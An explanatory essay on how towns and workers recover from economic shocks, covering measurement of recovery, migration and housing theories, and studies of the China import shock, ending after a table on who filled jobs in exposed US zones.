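# Which communities recover after technological and economic shocks, and what that implies for AI transition scenarios

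## What recovery means and how it is measured

Economists study how long the damage from employment shocks lasts and who bears it. These shocks include import surges, recessions, waves of plant closures and machines that replace labour. Forecasts of how artificial intelligence (AI) will affect work often rely on how earlier shocks ended. But "recovery" can mean several things, and a town can recover in some of these senses but not in others.

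A hypothetical town has 100,000 working-age adults and 70,000 jobs. Nobody commutes in or out, so the number of jobs equals the number of employed residents. A shock destroys 5,000 jobs. Ten years later, the town has 72,000 jobs and 108,000 working-age adults. It has regained all the jobs it lost and added 2,000 more. But the share of adults with a job has fallen from 70 percent to 66.7 percent, because the population grew faster than employment. And 3,000 of the 5,000 displaced workers, meaning people whose jobs disappeared through no fault of their own, are not working.

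### Places, people and the nation

A place recovers when its totals or averages, such as its job count, employment rate or income, return to the path they would have followed without the shock. People recover when those who lived or worked in the area before the shock return to the employment and earnings they would otherwise have had, wherever they live now. A town can regain its old job count even though its employment rate and most of the people first hit have not recovered.

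Both definitions compare the outcome with what would have happened without the shock, which nobody can observe. The figure of 70,000 jobs is the right baseline only if the town's employment would otherwise have stayed flat for ten years. If similar towns grew by a tenth over the decade, this one should have 77,000 jobs, and its 72,000 are a shortfall. Similarly, some of the 5,000 workers would have retired or fallen ill anyway. If 4,000 of them would still have been working, the shock accounts for 2,000 of the 3,000 who now have no job. Researchers put much of their effort into estimating what would have happened without the shock, usually from areas or workers that it affected less.

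People can also recover when the place they lived in does not. If all 5,000 had moved away and found equally good jobs, they would have recovered, but the town would be smaller. An area's employment rate can even fall without anyone who already lived there being harmed. Yagan (2017), in *Employment Hysteresis from the Great Recession*, points out that a slump lowers local living costs, which may attract or keep people who are out of the workforce for other reasons, such as the retired and the disabled.

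Whether an area appears to have recovered also depends on which population its jobs are divided by. *Places versus People* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2025), a study of US areas exposed to Chinese import competition, measures changes in an area's jobs against its initial working-age population. An OECD chapter by Barreto, Hijzen and colleagues does the same for regions in 14 countries, and a note to one of its charts calls the result an employment rate. On that measure, the invented town rose from 70 to 72 percent. If the same 72,000 jobs are divided by the number of adults who live there now, it fell to 66.7 percent. The fixed denominator tracks job creation, while the current one shows the share of residents who have work, so a reader who confuses them will mistake a fall in that share for a recovery. In the US areas studied, the number of jobs more than fully rebounded after 2010, but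 the employment-to-population ratio, the share of working-age residents with a job, stayed low.

The closest thing to an official US measure of how individuals recover is a survey that the Bureau of Labor Statistics reports every two years. It covers workers who lost a job because the plant closed or moved, there was too little work, or the employer abolished the position. *Worker Displacement* (2026) reports that 3.3 million people lost a job they had held for at least three years for one of these reasons between 2023 and 2025. In January 2026, 66.1 percent of them had work again, 18.3 percent were unemployed and 15.7 percent were outside the labour force. Having work again is a low bar for recovery, because many people return to lower pay. Among those who had gone from one full-time job to another and reported their old pay, only about 49 percent were earning as much as before or more,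 down from about 62 percent in the survey two years earlier. The survey looks back three years at most and has no comparison group, so it shows how displaced workers are doing but not how they would have done if they had kept their jobs.

An aggregate rebound occurs when national employment or output returns to its earlier path, regardless of what happens to particular areas or workers. If another town gained 5,000 jobs in the year the invented town lost 5,000, national employment would not have dipped. Hysteresis is a lasting change in employment or earnings caused by a shock that has ended. The invented town shows hysteresis if, long after the shock has ended, its employment rate is still below the path it would have taken without the shock.

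### Why the unemployment rate can look healed

The unemployment rate, the most familiar measure of a labour market, is a poor measure of recovery because it can fall when people stop looking for work. In *The Employment Situation* (2026), the Bureau of Labor Statistics counts people as unemployed only if they had no work in the survey week, were available for work and had made specific efforts to find it in the previous four weeks (those awaiting recall from a layoff need not search). The rate is the number of unemployed people as a percentage of the labour force, which consists of the employed and the unemployed. Someone who stops looking is no longer counted in either the unemployed or the labour force. In October 2026, 7.1 million Americans were unemployed by this definition, and another 6.0 million wanted a job but were not counted as unemployed.

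Suppose that 3,000 adults in the invented town were looking for work before the shock. The labour force was then 73,000 and the unemployment rate 4.1 percent. When the 5,000 lose their jobs and start to search, the rate jumps to 11 percent. Ten years on, 72,000 people have jobs and, let us say, 3,000 are again looking, which gives a rate of 4.0 percent. By this gauge the town is slightly better off than before. But the number of adults neither working nor searching has risen from 27,000 to 33,000. An identity ties the measures together:

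employment-to-population ratio = participation rate × (1 − unemployment rate)

The participation rate is the labour force as a share of the population. In the town it fell from 73 to 69.4 percent, which accounts for the whole loss of employment. When people stop both working and looking for work, economists call it labour-force exit. Early retirement and disability benefits are common routes.

The United States went through something like this after the Great Recession of 2007–09. Unemployment rose from 5.0 to 10.0 percent and was back at 5.0 in 2015, but Yagan shows that the employment rate was still 3.6 percentage points below its 2007 level. Part of that gap came from the aging of the population, because the official employment rate covers everyone aged 16 and over. Holding the age mix at its 2007 level reduces the fall to 2.0 points. Among people aged 25 to 54, few of whom have retired,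 the fall was 2.6 points. We cannot tell from national figures alone whether the recession or some slower national trend caused the part of the fall that aging does not explain.

A fall in participation does not always mean that workers have given up. US unemployment fell to 4.0 percent in November 2026 while payrolls shrank by 6,000. *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026) attributes the lower rate to a labour force that lost about 178,000 people. That loss is well within the noise of the household survey, where even a change in employment must reach about 650,000 to be statistically significant. Low immigration also holds the labour force down. In Xinhua's *U.S. unexpectedly sheds jobs in November* (2026), the economist Dean Baker says that with net immigration near zero, recent job growth is enough to keep unemployment from rising.

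### Local exposure

To learn what a shock did, researchers need to know how hard it hit each area. Counting the jobs each area lost will not do, since a town may lose a factory through bad management or a local housing bust. The usual solution combines what the area did before the shock with what happened to each industry nationally:

exposure of area i = Σₖ sᵢₖ × gₖ

Here sᵢₖ is the share of area i's initial employment in industry k, gₖ is the national shock to that industry, and the sum runs over all industries. Economists call this a shift-share measure. *A Practical Guide to Shift-Share Instruments* (Borusyak, Hull and Jaravel, 2024) derives one version from simple accounting. A town's employment growth equals the sum of its industries' growth rates, each weighted by that industry's initial share of the town's jobs. Replacing the local growth rates with national ones gives the growth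 the town would have had if each of its industries had grown at its national rate.

In an example with two more hypothetical towns, a shock cuts national employment by 30 percent in furniture making and 10 percent in machinery, and does not affect other industries.

| Industry | National shock | Share of jobs, furniture town | Share of jobs, hospital town |
|---|---|---|---|
| Furniture | −30% | 20% | 2% |
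| Machinery | −10% | 10% | 4% |
| All other | 0% | 70% | 94% |
| **Exposure** | | **−7%** | **−1%** |

For the furniture town the sum is 0.20 × (−30) + 0.10 × (−10) = −7 percent, and for the hospital town it is 0.02 × (−30) + 0.04 × (−10) = −1 percent. These figures measure each town's exposure to the shock. The furniture town may lose more than 7 percent of its jobs if laid-off workers stop eating in its restaurants, or less if a warehouse moves into the empty plant.

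Researchers can measure a shock by something other than a change in jobs. Autor and colleagues measure the trade shock by the growth of Chinese imports in each industry relative to the size of its US market, and Barreto and colleagues measure the technology shock by the number of digital patents relevant to each industry.

Even when exposure is calculated correctly, comparing more and less exposed towns needs a justification, and Borusyak and colleagues set out two arguments that can provide one. The first is that the national shocks hit many industries more or less at random, so badly hit industries did not happen to cluster in towns already in decline. The second is that towns with different industries would have followed parallel trends without the shock. Both arguments can fail. A common problem arises when a shock reaches only manufacturing and hits every factory industry equally. Exposure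 is then proportional to the manufacturing share, so the study compares factory towns with the rest and cannot separate the shock from everything else that was happening to factory towns. Barreto and colleagues therefore control for each region's initial manufacturing share when they study trade.

### From relative effects to national ones

Suppose the furniture town and the hospital town are equal in size and make up a whole country. If the furniture town loses 9 percent of its jobs and the hospital town loses 3 percent, the country loses 6 percent. If the furniture town loses 6 percent and the hospital town loses none, the country loses 3 percent. If the furniture town loses 3 percent and the hospital town gains 3 percent, the country loses none. In all three cases, the towns' job changes differ by six percentage points, and so does their exposure. A researcher who compares the towns will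 therefore estimate each time that one more point of exposure reduces employment by 1 percent. This is a relative effect, so it leaves out anything that changes employment equally in all areas.

The economist Benjamin Moll's lecture slides *From Cross-section to Aggregates* put the point in a line of algebra. Let an area's outcome be

yᵢ = α + βxᵢ + γX + εᵢ

where xᵢ is the area's own exposure, X the average exposure of all areas, and εᵢ whatever else affects the area. A comparison of areas recovers β. It cannot recover γ, because X is the same for everyone and disappears into the constant, hence the name "missing intercept" for the problem. The national effect per point of average exposure is β + γ. In the three versions of the invented country β is always 1, while γ is 0.5, −0.25 and −1. Multiplying the relative effect by the average exposure of −4 percent, as one might be tempted to do,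 gives a national loss of 4 percent, which is wrong in all three. A well-known early estimate, that Chinese competition explained a quarter of the fall in US manufacturing employment, came from scaling up in this way, and the slides warn that the step needs strong assumptions.

*Regional Data in Macroeconomics* (Chodorow-Reich 2019) distinguishes three possible components of γ. The shock may spill over into the comparison areas and contaminate them. Spillovers too small to notice in any one area may still add up to a large total. And some variables, such as the central bank's interest rate, respond to a national shock but not to a local one.

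In Chodorow-Reich's simplest example, a fixed national supply of workers moves freely between regions, and one region starts to subsidise production. For example, with 100 regions and a responsiveness of 2, a one percent subsidy raises employment in that region by 1.98 percent and lowers it in each of the other 99 by 0.02 percent. Comparing that region with the others gives an effect of 2 percent, but national employment does not change, because the subsidy only moved workers around. Theory can sometimes establish the direction of the spillovers, which makes the local estimate an upper or lower bound on the national effect.

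Local estimates leave out a shock's national effect. Researchers usually estimate it with a model of the whole economy, so the answer depends on the model's assumptions. Matthes, Nagasaka and Schwartzman (2025), in *Estimating the Missing Intercept*, instead combine local estimates with the movement of national and local series over time. Quarterly county data showed a clear national effect of stock-market wealth on employment, but annual state data provided little information about the national effect of government spending. Yagan notes that simple extrapolation from local estimates would attribute 58 to 76 percent of the 2007–2015 fall in working-age employment to the Great Recession, but that the true figure depends on how the areas affected one another.

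Brad Hershbein and Bryan Stuart compared US metropolitan areas after five recessions and found that the harder-hit ones were still behind nearly a decade later. Their method shows how far areas diverge but does not estimate their overall recovery, according to the American Economic Association's summary of their work, *The distributional consequences of recessions* (2024). A hard-hit area can regain all its jobs and still trail areas that grew in the meantime, and the gap can remain even after the national economy rebounds.

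### What each kind of study observes

Studies of areas compare jobs, residents and incomes before and after a shock, but they don't show whether the people working at the end are the ones who were working at the start. Linked worker records can show this because they follow the same person from one employer to the next. Autor and colleagues build theirs mainly from unemployment-insurance records in 43 states, while Yagan uses federal tax records, which also cover people who moved anywhere in the country. Such records can still be incomplete. In the data of Barreto and colleagues, a worker who becomes self-employed or takes a job abroad looks the same as one with no work. Disasters make cause and effect easier to separate because they strike on a known date and for reasons unrelated to the local economy, though unlike plant closures they also destroy homes and bring in aid and insurance money.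 City histories span decades and cover universities, local leadership and luck, but the cases are few, and researchers tend to choose them already knowing how they ended. Economic models can estimate the national effect that comparisons of areas leave out, but only by assuming how readily people move or change occupation, which is often what is in dispute. Only live monitoring, through monthly surveys and payroll data, can detect a shock while it is under way, but the figures are noisy and give little indication of what would have happened otherwise.

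## Theories of why a place returns to its old path or does not

In the most influential optimistic account, a place recovers because people leave. *Regional Evolutions* (Blanchard and Katz, 1992) examined how US states adjusted to job losses in the four decades after the Second World War. It found that unemployment and labor force participation typically returned to normal within five to seven years. Most of the lost jobs never came back, but by then enough people had moved away that there were enough jobs for those who stayed.

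### Recovery through migration

In this account, demand falls for something a state produces. Employers cut jobs, unemployment rises and wages fall. Low wages attract firms, but low wages and scarce jobs also lead workers to leave and discourage others from coming. The state regains many of its jobs if firms arrive quickly, but firms lose their reason to come if workers leave first. Blanchard and Katz give the example of Lowell, Massachusetts, home of the computer maker Wang, where unemployment averaged 9.7 percent in 1991 after demand for minicomputers collapsed. A microcomputer firm could have hired skilled people there at low wages if it had arrived before they moved away.

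Their simplest model, which leaves out unemployment, turns this race into a formula. Suppose a shock lowers the wage that employers will pay the existing workforce by 1 percent. In the long run wages return to normal, and employment ends up lower by

b / (a + bd) percent

Here b is how fast workers leave when wages are low, a is how fast incoming firms push wages back up, and d is how much wages fall when the workforce grows by 1 percent. If d is 1, employment ends up 0.5 percent lower when workers and firms move equally fast, and 0.75 percent lower when workers move three times as fast as firms. Adding unemployment to the model makes the lasting loss larger, because Blanchard and Katz assume that high unemployment drives workers away without attracting firms.

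To estimate the timing, they tracked each state's employment, unemployment and participation relative to the national average from 1978 to 1990, and treated unexpected changes in employment as changes in employers' demand for labour. In the first year, for every 100 jobs a state lost, about 30 more people were unemployed and 5 had left the labour force. Net out-migration (departures minus arrivals) accounted for the other 65, or for 40 when they used household surveys instead of employers' records. An initial job loss of 1 percent grew to 2 percent after four years and then settled at about 1.3 percent. After five to seven years, migration accounted for all of the loss.

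Lower pay played only a small part in the adjustment. After an initial 1 percent job loss, manufacturing wages fell by at most about 0.4 percent and house prices by about 2 percent, so wages bought almost as much as before. Blanchard and Katz conclude that people moved mainly because jobs were scarce, and that low wages created few new jobs.

This kind of recovery requires enough migration to push population below its earlier path by the same percentage as employment. The people who move need not be the ones who lost their jobs, since a nurse who leaves town also leaves a vacancy, but they need somewhere better to go. Blanchard and Katz measured each state against the national average, so their result is no evidence that states would recover from a shock that destroys jobs everywhere.

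Hershbein and Stuart (2023), in *The Evolution of Local Labor Markets after Recessions*, dispute that the employment rate recovered. They simulated areas where it never did and applied Blanchard and Katz's method to the simulated data. The method wrongly indicated a recovery, and the error would have remained serious even with 100 years of data. They also compared actual metropolitan areas after recessions. Seven to nine years after the low point, about half of the fall in employment came from population loss and the other half from a lower employment rate.

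### How slow migration prolongs a low employment rate

Even if migration works as Blanchard and Katz describe, the employment rate can stay low for decades if it works slowly. Call the percentage by which the employment rate is below its no-shock level the gap. Each year, population adjustment closes a fraction k of the gap, and further job losses widen it by d percent:

gap next year = (1 − k) × gap this year + d

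Suppose a shock lowers the invented town's employment rate from 70 to 63 percent, a gap of 10 percent. The table gives the size of this gap in later years, in percent.

| Share of gap closed each year | Further job loss each year | After 5 years | After 10 years | After 20 years | Settles at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | none | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0 |
| 10% | none | 5.9 | 3.5 | 1.2 | 0 |
| 40% | 0.5% | 1.9 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
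| 10% | 0.5% | 8.0 | 6.7 | 5.6 | 5.0 |

If the job losses stop, the gap eventually closes, whether migration is fast or slow. If they continue, the gap settles at d/k, the size at which each year's population adjustment only offsets that year's job losses. With slow migration, losing one job in 200 each year keeps the town's employment rate below 67 percent indefinitely.

Amior and Manning (2017), in *The Persistence of Local Joblessness*, estimated the actual speed using US census data for 1950 to 2010 from 722 commuting zones, which are groups of counties where most people both live and work. If employment falls by 10 percent and stays there, their estimates imply that population falls by 7.0 percent in the first decade, leaving the employment rate 3.0 percent lower. Population falls by another 1.2 percent in the second decade, leaving the rate 1.8 percent lower. Population closes 70 percent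 of the gap in the first decade but only 40 percent of the remainder in the second, perhaps because the most mobile people leave first. This slowdown could help explain why Blanchard and Katz found a faster recovery, since they projected the first couple of years' responses far into the future.

But slow migration alone cannot explain why local joblessness persists so long. The correlation between commuting zones' employment rates in one decade and the next is 0.86, and across six decades it is still 0.52. Differences in climate, age or education explain little of this. In Amior and Manning's model, the effect of a single shock largely fades within three or four decades. The model matches the data only if between half and four-fifths of each decade's shock to labour demand carries over into the next. That is plausible, because farming and then manufacturing shrank nationally for decades,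 and areas tended to keep the industries they had. When Amior and Manning predicted each area's job growth from its mix of industries, about 70 percent of one decade's shock carried over. They estimate that if labour demand in an area grows 1 percent less per decade than elsewhere, its employment rate ends up about 2 percent lower for as long as that continues.

Hershbein and Stuart looked for repeated shocks of this kind in areas that recessions had hit hard but found none. So steady industrial decline may explain why some regions have had low employment for generations, but something else must make the effects of a single recession last.

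### Lost skills and labour-force exit

People who go years without work may lose skills, contacts and the confidence of employers, and so stay jobless when demand returns. Retraining can help, but only as fast as course places open up. If skill decay is the cause, workers from a hard-hit area should still struggle after moving somewhere with plenty of jobs, and those who were out of work longest should struggle most. If the workers who move do as well as similar workers there, the problem was weak demand at home. Yagan's evidence from the Great Recession fits both skill decay and weak demand, but does not fit the idea that people had become less willing to move.

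Other workers leave the labour force. They then stop pushing down wages, and lower wages might have attracted firms. They also have less reason to move to where the jobs are. When this happens, the unemployment rate returns to normal while participation stays low. Amior and Manning found this pattern over the decades. When an area began a decade with a low employment rate, its labour force adjusted fully within ten years, but population change closed only about 40 percent of the gap. The difference was people who stayed and did not work. Older workers were especially likely to drop out instead of moving.

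Blanchard and Katz thought that labour-force exit would not matter in the long run, because workers who retired early after a shock would have retired within seven years anyway. That may be true of a 60-year-old, but someone who stops working at 35 could be out of the labour force for three decades. In Hershbein and Stuart's more general account, the employment rate stays low if demand for labour stays low and people give up work more readily than they move away.

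### Cheap, durable housing

Cities grow and shrink differently because houses go up quickly but last for decades. When demand for homes rises, builders add houses at roughly the cost of construction, so population grows and prices change little. When demand falls, the houses remain, and prices drop until somebody is willing to live in them, even if that price is too low for anyone to build new ones. Glaeser and Gyourko (2005), in *Urban Decline and Durable Housing*, tested this idea on 321 US cities between 1970 and 2000. House prices fell 1.8 percent for each 1 percent of population lost, but rose only 0.23 percent for each 1 percent gained. Building a modest house cost about $98,000 in 2000 dollars, but in 1980 the typical house sold for well below that in at least a quarter of the 102 larger cities they examined.

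In Glaeser and Gyourko's theory, skilled workers leave when wages fall, and people with weaker ties to the labour market move into the cheap homes. The city keeps most of its population but has fewer workers. If this is right, poverty and population loss should be linked only because declining cities have a lot of cheap housing. Glaeser and Gyourko report that the link does disappear once they account for the housing.

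Notowidigdo (2020), in *The Incidence of Local Labor Demand Shocks*, argues that less-skilled workers tend to stay put after a bad shock because they lose less by staying than more-skilled workers do. Housing takes up a larger share of their budgets, so they gain more when it gets cheaper, and public benefits replace some of their lost income. The benefits account for most of the difference between the two groups. Economists had usually assumed that less-skilled workers faced higher moving costs, but Notowidigdo estimates that these costs are modest and about the same for both groups. When Notowidigdo simulated replacing the benefits with moving subsidies, the mix of skills in an area changed much less after a shock. Population still fell less after bad shocks than it rose after good ones, because the existing housing remained.

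On this view, cheap housing compensates poorer residents more than it traps them, and landlords, homeowners and taxpayers bear much of the cost of the shock. This view is less convincing for poorer residents who own their homes, since the model treats everyone as a renter. An owner whose house has lost half its value can afford less housing anywhere else. However, Amior and Manning found little sign that house prices affected population growth once they accounted for local employment.

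The two housing studies disagree about prices. Notowidigdo found that good and bad shocks of equal size moved house prices by similar amounts, whereas Glaeser and Gyourko's theory implies that prices fall more after a bad shock than they rise after a good one. The housing mechanism describes individual cities better than whole labour markets. Of the 50 largest commuting zones in 1950, only Pittsburgh's lost population over the next six decades, according to Amior and Manning. When cities lost population, it was usually because people had moved to the suburbs.

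### Lost clusters, spending and tax revenue

Firms often depend on others nearby. Several manufacturers may share a toolmaker, a haulage company and a pool of trained workers. If a shock closes enough of them, the toolmaker closes too, which raises costs for the surviving manufacturers and deters newcomers. Blanchard and Katz noted that growth would lead to more growth if a state became more attractive to firms the more products it made. They left this out of their model because steady differences in growth between states fitted the postwar data well, though they thought such effects might matter more for cities. Autor and colleagues, citing work by Rafael Dix-Carneiro and Brian Kovak, suggest that the breakup of industry clusters may deter new firms from entering places hit by a shock.

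If a cluster has unravelled, firms that the shock did not hit directly should have become less productive, or left, because their neighbours had gone. Few firms should have replaced them, even where wages and rents had fallen. A broad loss of local jobs is weaker evidence, because a loss of customers would also cause it. Hershbein and Stuart found that recessions led to lasting job losses across all sectors, which fits lost spending at least as well as lost clusters.

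Shops, restaurants and builders lose business when residents lose their wages or move away. If this is what holds a place back, these businesses should shrink along with the local population, while firms that sell to the rest of the country should not. Amior and Manning estimate that population falls by 7 percent within a decade when employment falls by 10 percent, and that a 10 percent fall in population reduces local employment by about 7.9 percent. Together, these estimates imply that an initial 10 percent loss of jobs leads 7 percent of the population to leave, which eliminates another 5.5 percent of jobs and leads more people to leave. Each round is about 55 percent as large as the one before, so the total loss of jobs comes to about 10/(1 − 0.55), or 22 percent. The 7.9 percent estimate is the less reliable of the two because it relies on population growth in places with mild winters,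 and stricter versions are too imprecise to be useful.

A weak labour market attracts some employers. Amior and Manning estimate that when an area's employment rate is 10 percent too low at the start of a decade, this adds 2.1 percent to employment over the following ten years. But in *Local joblessness has persisted because of persistent job loss*, a plain-language summary of their research, Amior and Manning (2015) argue that although low wages and a surplus of workers might draw firms to declining cities, large outflows of people ultimately undo these advantages.

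Tax revenue falls along with wages, sales and house prices, while the cost of maintaining roads and paying pensions falls much less. Local governments then have to raise tax rates or cut services, and either can drive away firms and residents. Blanchard and Katz suggested that this might keep firms out of depressed states despite the cheap labour. A good test would compare equally depressed towns where the state government replaced the lost revenue in some but not in others. If budget trouble deters firms, they should avoid the towns that received no help.

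### When leaving helps and when it hurts

The people most likely to leave are often those whose loss harms a town most. Amior and Manning estimate that when employment among college graduates fell by 10 percent, the graduate population fell by 9.1 percent within the decade, compared with 6.7 percent for non-graduates. People aged 25 to 44 also responded more than those aged 45 to 64. Leaving helps those who find better work elsewhere, but Blanchard and Katz point out that unemployed workers who cannot borrow may have to leave even when they would be better off waiting for a local recovery.

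When people leave a town, the effect on those who stay depends on how many jobs disappear too. Suppose a town has 100,000 adults and 65,000 jobs, and 10,000 adults leave. If all the jobs remained, the employment rate would rise from 65 to 72 percent. If employment responds as strongly as Amior and Manning estimate, the town loses about 5,200 jobs, and the rate rises only to 66.5 percent. If the leavers spent more than average, employed other people or ran businesses that depended on them, the town might lose 7,700 jobs, and the rate would fall to 63.7 percent. The rate falls whenever employment shrinks by a larger percentage than population. Homeowners can lose even when the employment rate rises, because there are fewer buyers for their houses and fewer taxpayers to share the town's fixed costs.

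To show that selective departure is holding a place back, a study would have to find that the people who stay do worse than similar people in places that kept their graduates. A fall in the share of graduates is not enough evidence, because it lowers the average employment rate even if every remaining resident does as well as before. Hershbein and Stuart find tentative evidence that changes in who lives in an area explain only a minority of the lasting fall in employment rates and earnings after recessions. Most of the fall seems to reflect lasting harm to individuals.

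People do not necessarily leave hard-hit places. Hershbein and Stuart found that after the recessions of 2001 and 2007–09, population fell in the worst-affected areas because fewer people moved in, while departures declined. Autor and colleagues found that both arrivals and departures also fell in areas exposed to Chinese imports. Fewer arrivals still mean less competition for the remaining jobs, but they do not move displaced workers to places with more work. Migration can therefore help restore a local average even if most of those workers stay where they are.

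### Slow recovery or a second stable state

Many of these mechanisms only delay a place's return to a normal employment rate. Workers whose skills have decayed eventually retire and younger people replace them, and houses that nobody will pay to rebuild eventually collapse. Even a steady decline in labour demand holds the employment rate down only while the decline continues. These delays can outlast a working life, so the eventual recovery may be little comfort to the people involved.

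A place has a second stable state if it would stay depressed even after the original shock had fully reversed. Suppose a toolmaker needs ten local factories to stay in business, and no factory will open without a toolmaker nearby. A town with 14 factories that loses three keeps its toolmaker and can grow back. If it loses five, the toolmaker closes, and no factory opens even when demand returns in full. Losing a cluster of linked firms is the most plausible source of such a trap, but a spiral of rising taxes and worsening services could also produce one.

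Lost spending probably does not create a trap by itself. At the strength Amior and Manning estimate, each round of lost jobs and lost spending is smaller than the last, so the loop magnifies the initial loss but eventually stops. But they average across hundreds of areas and assume that a shock's effects are proportional to its size, so their estimate could miss a threshold that only a few places crossed. A permanent drop in the number of jobs is not evidence of a trap either, because in Blanchard and Katz's model a state can settle at any size and still have normal unemployment.

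A low employment rate ten years after a shock could mean that a place is recovering slowly or that it is stuck in a trap. Comparing similar places whose shocks differed only slightly would provide better evidence. If they recover at different speeds but end up with similar employment rates, the recovery was slow. If their rates end up far apart, one of the places probably crossed a threshold. Temporary aid provides another test. If a place is already recovering slowly, aid only speeds up the recovery, and similar places without aid eventually catch up. If aid kept the place from falling into a trap, the difference would last long after the aid ended.

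## Places and workers after the surge of Chinese imports

In 1991 China supplied 3.1 percent of the manufactured goods that countries sold abroad, and by 2015 it supplied 17.6 percent, according to *On the Persistence of the China Shock* (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2021). The surge hit some American factory areas hard and barely touched others, and it levelled off around 2010. Researchers have since followed the exposed areas for almost a decade, long enough to check Blanchard and Katz's finding that unemployment and labor force participation return to normal within five to seven years of a shock.

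### Separating Chinese competition from American decline

Autor, Dorn and Hanson (2013), in *The China Syndrome*, compared the 722 commuting zones that cover the mainland United States between 1990 and 2007. They measured each zone's exposure with the shift-share formula, taking the growth in Chinese imports per American worker in each industry as the national shock. Two zones with the same number of factory workers could have very different exposure if one made furniture and the other made paper.

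Import growth alone is a flawed measure of Chinese competition because imports also respond to events in America. In a housing boom, Americans buy more furniture, so Chinese imports and local furniture jobs rise together and the competition looks harmless. If American furniture makers fail for unrelated reasons, imports replace their products and the job losses are wrongly attributed to China. To remove these effects, Autor and colleagues looked at Chinese sales to eight other rich countries (Australia, Denmark, Finland, Germany, Japan, New Zealand, Spain and Switzerland) and used only the part of US import growth that those sales could predict. If Chinese furniture sales were also rising in Denmark and Japan, the likely cause was in China, which was freeing its markets and joined the World Trade Organization in 2001.

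This method fails if the rich countries all changed in the same way at the same time. If demand for furniture rose everywhere at once, Chinese sales to Denmark would reflect that demand and not China's reforms. One check is whether a zone's later exposure is linked to its earlier job losses, which would suggest that it was already in decline. Autor and colleagues report that four studies ran such tests and found no link in the large majority of cases.

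In the more exposed zones, unemployment rose, while labor force participation and wages fell. Spending on unemployment, disability, retirement and health benefits rose sharply. But the data ended in 2007, while imports were still climbing, so nobody could tell whether the damage was lasting or the recovery had yet to begin.

### What the 86 percent means

The 2021 follow-up extended the comparison to 2019. By then the market share of Chinese imports had stopped rising but had not fallen, so there was no particular reason to expect factory jobs to return. The open question was whether new jobs in other industries, or surplus workers moving away, had restored the employment rate.

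The loss of factory work kept growing for several years after the surge in Chinese imports levelled off. The follow-up study measures exposure by each industry's import growth relative to the size of its US market, instead of its workforce. For each percentage point of exposure, the share of working-age adults with a manufacturing job was 1.45 points lower by 2007, 1.90 points lower by 2015 and 1.79 points lower by 2019. At the average commuting zone's exposure, the fall by 2019 was 1.59 points. The estimate from household surveys is 1.49 points. Autor and colleagues use the midpoint, 1.54 points, which is 55 percent of the actual fall in that share.

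They also estimate that a lower overall employment rate "absorbed" 86 percent of the manufacturing loss. This means that when an exposed zone lost 100 manufacturing jobs relative to other zones, its total employment fell by about 86, because other industries offset only 14. The estimate is roughly midway between the ratios from two kinds of data. In data that count jobs, each point of exposure lowered total employment by 1.74 points and manufacturing employment by 1.79 points, a ratio of 97 percent. In the household surveys, the figures are 1.23 and 1.67, a ratio of 74 percent.

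The area data do not follow individual workers, so they do not show that 86 of every 100 laid-off workers stayed jobless. If a laid-off machinist takes a warehouse job that a school-leaver would otherwise have got, the machinist is back at work, but the zone still has one fewer employed person. *The China Shock and Its Enduring Effects*, a summary of the paper from the Stanford research centre SCCEI, wrongly describes laid-off workers as turning almost one for one into the long-term unemployed. That description is also wrong because not everyone without a job counts as unemployed.

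The ratios are also imprecise. Given the published margins of error, each point of exposure may have lowered total employment by between 0.3 and 3.2 points in the jobs data, and by between 0.5 and 2.0 points in the surveys. Employment rates in exposed zones were clearly still depressed in 2019, but other industries may have replaced anywhere from none to most of the lost factory work.

### Places where other work filled the gap

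Part of this imprecision comes from averaging over places that fared very differently. Employment losses lasted in zones with few college graduates, but in zones with many, growth elsewhere in the local economy eventually more than made up for them. Autor and colleagues confirmed this split, which Nicholas Bloom and co-authors had reported earlier, and also found that zones that depended on a narrow set of industries did worse.

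Most of the zones that Chinese imports hit hardest were vulnerable ones. Of the 38 most exposed zones, 33 had more than a quarter of their jobs in manufacturing in 2000, compared with a national median of 15.4 percent. In 33 of the 38, fewer than a fifth of working-age adults had a college education.

Autor and colleagues suggest that graduates helped because they were in demand in industries that were growing nationally. Industrial specialisation may have hurt because the decline of one industry weakened the firms around it, as the theory of lost clusters predicts. They find some support for both explanations but don't claim to have settled the question. Zones with more graduates also differ from others in many other ways, so the comparison doesn't show that bringing graduates to a struggling town would have enabled it to recover.

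An earlier wave of imports fits the same pattern. Japanese exports of cars and other durable goods surged between 1975 and 1985. According to a summary by Autor and colleagues, Katherine Eriksson and co-authors detected no effect on employment rates in American commuting zones. The areas exposed to the East Asian export booms of that period had relatively high incomes, many graduates and many patents. Stable overall employment could still hide losses for some groups, and Mary Kate Batistich and Timothy Bond found that the Japanese surge reduced manufacturing employment among Black workers relative to white workers.

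### Jobs that came back for other people

In *Places versus People*, Autor and colleagues followed individual workers from 2000 to 2019. They report the effect of raising a zone's exposure by one standard deviation, from average to high. The first three rows of the table give the change in jobs as a percentage of the zone's working-age population in 2000. The last row gives the change in the employment-to-population ratio in percentage points. All changes are relative to less exposed zones.

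| | By 2010 | By 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing jobs | −0.8 | −1.4 |
| Other jobs | +0.5 | +3.5 |
| All jobs | −0.3 | +2.1 |
| Employment-to-population ratio | −1.4 | −1.0 |

The manufacturing loss is large, about one factory job in seven. By 2019 growth in other jobs had more than replaced it, mostly after 2014. The employment ratio hardly recovered, because the population also grew. Autor and colleagues estimate that the working-age population of a highly exposed zone rose by about 5 percent relative to other zones. If a zone starts with 75 jobs per 100 adults and gains 2.1 jobs and 5 adults, the ratio falls to about 73.4 percent, a somewhat larger drop than the one they measured.

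To find out who filled the jobs, the researchers compared each person's position in 2000 with their position in 2019. People who worked in a zone in 2019 had, in 2000, worked there, worked in another zone, been adults without a recorded job, or been under 18. People who had worked there in 2000 but no longer did had moved to a job elsewhere, dropped out of the employment records, or passed the age of 64. The number of people entering minus the number leaving equals the change in jobs. The next table shows how much each flow contributed to the 2.1 points by 2019. The figure for people passing 64 is the total minus the other contributions.

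| Flow | Contribution to jobs |
|---|---|
| More workers who were under 18 in 2000 | +1.7 |
| More workers who were adults without a recorded job in 2000 | +1.0 |
| More of the 2000 workforce without a recorded job | −0.4 |
| Fewer workers arriving from other zones | −0.6 |
| Fewer workers leaving for other zones | +0.3 |
| Fewer workers passing age 64 | +0.1 |
| **Total** | **+2.1** |

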